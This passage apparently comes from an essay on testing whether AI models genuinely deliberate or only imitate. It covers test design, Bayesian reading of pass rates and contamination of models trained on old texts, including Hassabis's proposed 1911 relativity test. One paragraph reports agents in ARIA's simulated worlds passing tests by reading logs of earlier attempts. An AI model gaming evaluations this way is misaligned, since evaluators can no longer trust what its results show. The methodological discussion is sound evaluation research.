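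| Give people the same test | The model passes where careful people pass | The model keeps up on common problems and falls behind on rare ones | People may fail because they are tired or misread the task |

A good test adds new information partway through the model's reasoning, and the information should change the answer in only some of the runs. Suppose a model has to book a hall for 90 guests. One hall holds 100 and costs £800, and another holds 150 and costs £1,100. In one run, the researchers tell the model midway that 20 more people are coming, so the model should switch to the larger hall. In another, they tell it that 5 more are coming, and it should stay with the smaller one. The test needs both versions because a model that ignores new information would still pass the second, and a model that switches halls after any interruption would still pass the first.

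The same idea applies to rules. In ordinary chess, stalemate is a draw, so a player who is winning avoids it. If the rules change so that stalemate counts as a win, a player who weighs consequences should start aiming for it, while a model that merely imitates good chess will keep avoiding it, even if it can recite the new rule. The taxi networks failed in a similar way on detours, although they were given no notice of the road closures.

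To test for internal beliefs, researchers could find the internal state that records whether a file is locked, switch it from unlocked to locked, and watch what the agent does. If the agent writes that the file is locked and leaves it alone, what it writes and what it does depend on the same belief. To check that they hadn't just made the word "locked" more likely, the researchers could ask a question that doesn't mention the lock but whose answer depends on it, such as how long the whole job will take.

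Agents can also pass a test by finding information that the researchers forgot to hide. The British research agency ARIA (2026) built simulated worlds whose rules an agent has to discover by experiment. In early runs, agents sometimes looked through logs of previous attempts. This may well have involved deliberation, but not the kind ARIA wanted to measure.

Human results help calibrate all these tests. If careful people also keep avoiding stalemate for ten games, a model that does so shouldn't lose much credit. People often invent explanations of their own choices, so they would also fail a test that required a perfectly truthful account. But people and models can score equally well through different processes. Richardson and colleagues cite a study that gave 30 cognitive tasks to people and leading AI agents, in which measures of process distinguished the two even on tasks where they did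 equally well.

### How much does a pass prove?

A test is informative if deliberators and imitators pass it at different rates. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that a system deliberates as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if it deliberates) / P(pass if it imitates)

If it fails, the chances of failing take the place of the chances of passing. Here are two tests with invented pass rates:

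| | Deliberators pass | Imitators pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Test B | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |

Deliberators do better on test A than on test B, but passing B is much stronger evidence of deliberation. Someone who starts with even odds should be 60% confident after a pass on A and 89% confident after a pass on B. Five passes on A multiply the odds by only 7.6, assuming the results are independent. If the same shortcut works on all five versions, the last four passes add almost no evidence.

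How confident someone should be after a test also depends on how confident they were before it. A sceptic who puts the odds of genuine deliberation at 1 to 20 should be only about 29% confident after a model passes test B, and 76% confident after it passes a second, independent test of the same quality. Two people can therefore read the same result correctly and still disagree, though their views should move closer as good tests accumulate.

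Published tests also lose their value. If companies train models on problems like those in test B, an imitator's pass rate might rise from 10% to 60%, and a pass would then multiply the odds of genuine deliberation by only 1.3.

The rate at which imitators pass a test of deliberation is usually the hardest number to find, because nobody has a set of models known to be imitators. Researchers can build some, however, such as the networks that Kambhampati's group trained on searches through the wrong mazes. If such networks pass the test as often as other models do, the test isn't measuring whether the written search matters. Another useful control would be a model trained to write look-ahead and then choose its moves without using what it wrote.

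### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that should be almost impossible to pass by imitation. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), he suggested in February 2026 training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would see success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Success would also refute the claim in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models can't make such leaps.

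Several groups have begun training models on old texts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from before 1931. They showed it a few short programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. With 100 tries per problem, it got some right. Since it had never read about digital computers, it can't have memorised the answers, although it may have copied much of their form from the examples.

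Keeping later knowledge out of such models is difficult, although Levine and colleagues describe them as "contamination-free by construction". Old documents often carry the wrong date, and digital copies can contain modern additions. 张 reports that the 1930 model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A right answer about an event after 1913 suggests that modern text got in, but the model may also have learned about earlier events from a modern history book, so right answers about those don't prove that the data is clean.

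An independent researcher made the closest attempt so far at Hassabis's test by training a model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900. He gave it observations that classical physics couldn't explain and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. When asked about light knocking electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, and 张 describes it as imitating the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

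Failure here is weak evidence against deliberation, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed, and they could deliberate. Suppose a deliberating system of this size had a 1% chance of success and an imitator had a 0.01% chance. A success would multiply the odds that the system deliberates by 100, while a failure would multiply them by about 0.99, barely changing them. The old-text models are also small and were trained on far less text than the leading models, which makes their failures even less informative.

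A success would also need careful interpretation. Einstein published the idea behind the lift experiment, that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside, in 1907. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read it, and a researcher who includes it in the prompt gives away part of the discovery. A more informative test would count how many of Einstein's ideas a model needs before it can find the rest. A model that needs one hint is much closer to Einstein than a model that needs six, although both would fail the test as Hassabis stated it.

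Researchers can run a cheaper version of this test by asking modern models to rediscover known results. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark results into puzzles that avoid the field's own terms, and ask models to solve them. However, a model that has read about a famous result may recognise it despite the rewording, and recall the solution instead of working it out.

Many advances also fall between a routine deduction and general relativity. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the planetary orbit experiment, doubts that current models can infer a general law from sparse data. Yet he calls the unit distance result real conceptual progress, because the model introduced some small new abstractions while combining ideas already in the literature.

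### One question or several?

A real system may deliberate in some ways or on some tasks but not others. For example, a model may revise its conclusion whenever a premise changes but still choose poorly what to observe, or it may follow its plans closely in software tasks but ignore them in a game. Block's machine makes "genuine or imitation?" look like a single question because it never weighs anything.

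Some of the narrower questions have a yes-or-no answer on a particular occasion, such as whether a reply that a model foresaw changed its move. For the system as a whole, the answer depends on how often this happens, how many steps ahead the model looks and on which kinds of problem.

Averaging these answers into one score would hide differences that users need to know about. One model might always act on its look-ahead when it writes code but never when it gives medical advice, while another does so half the time in both. Both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of coding and medical problems. A programmer should still prefer the first model, and a hospital would be taking a serious risk with either.
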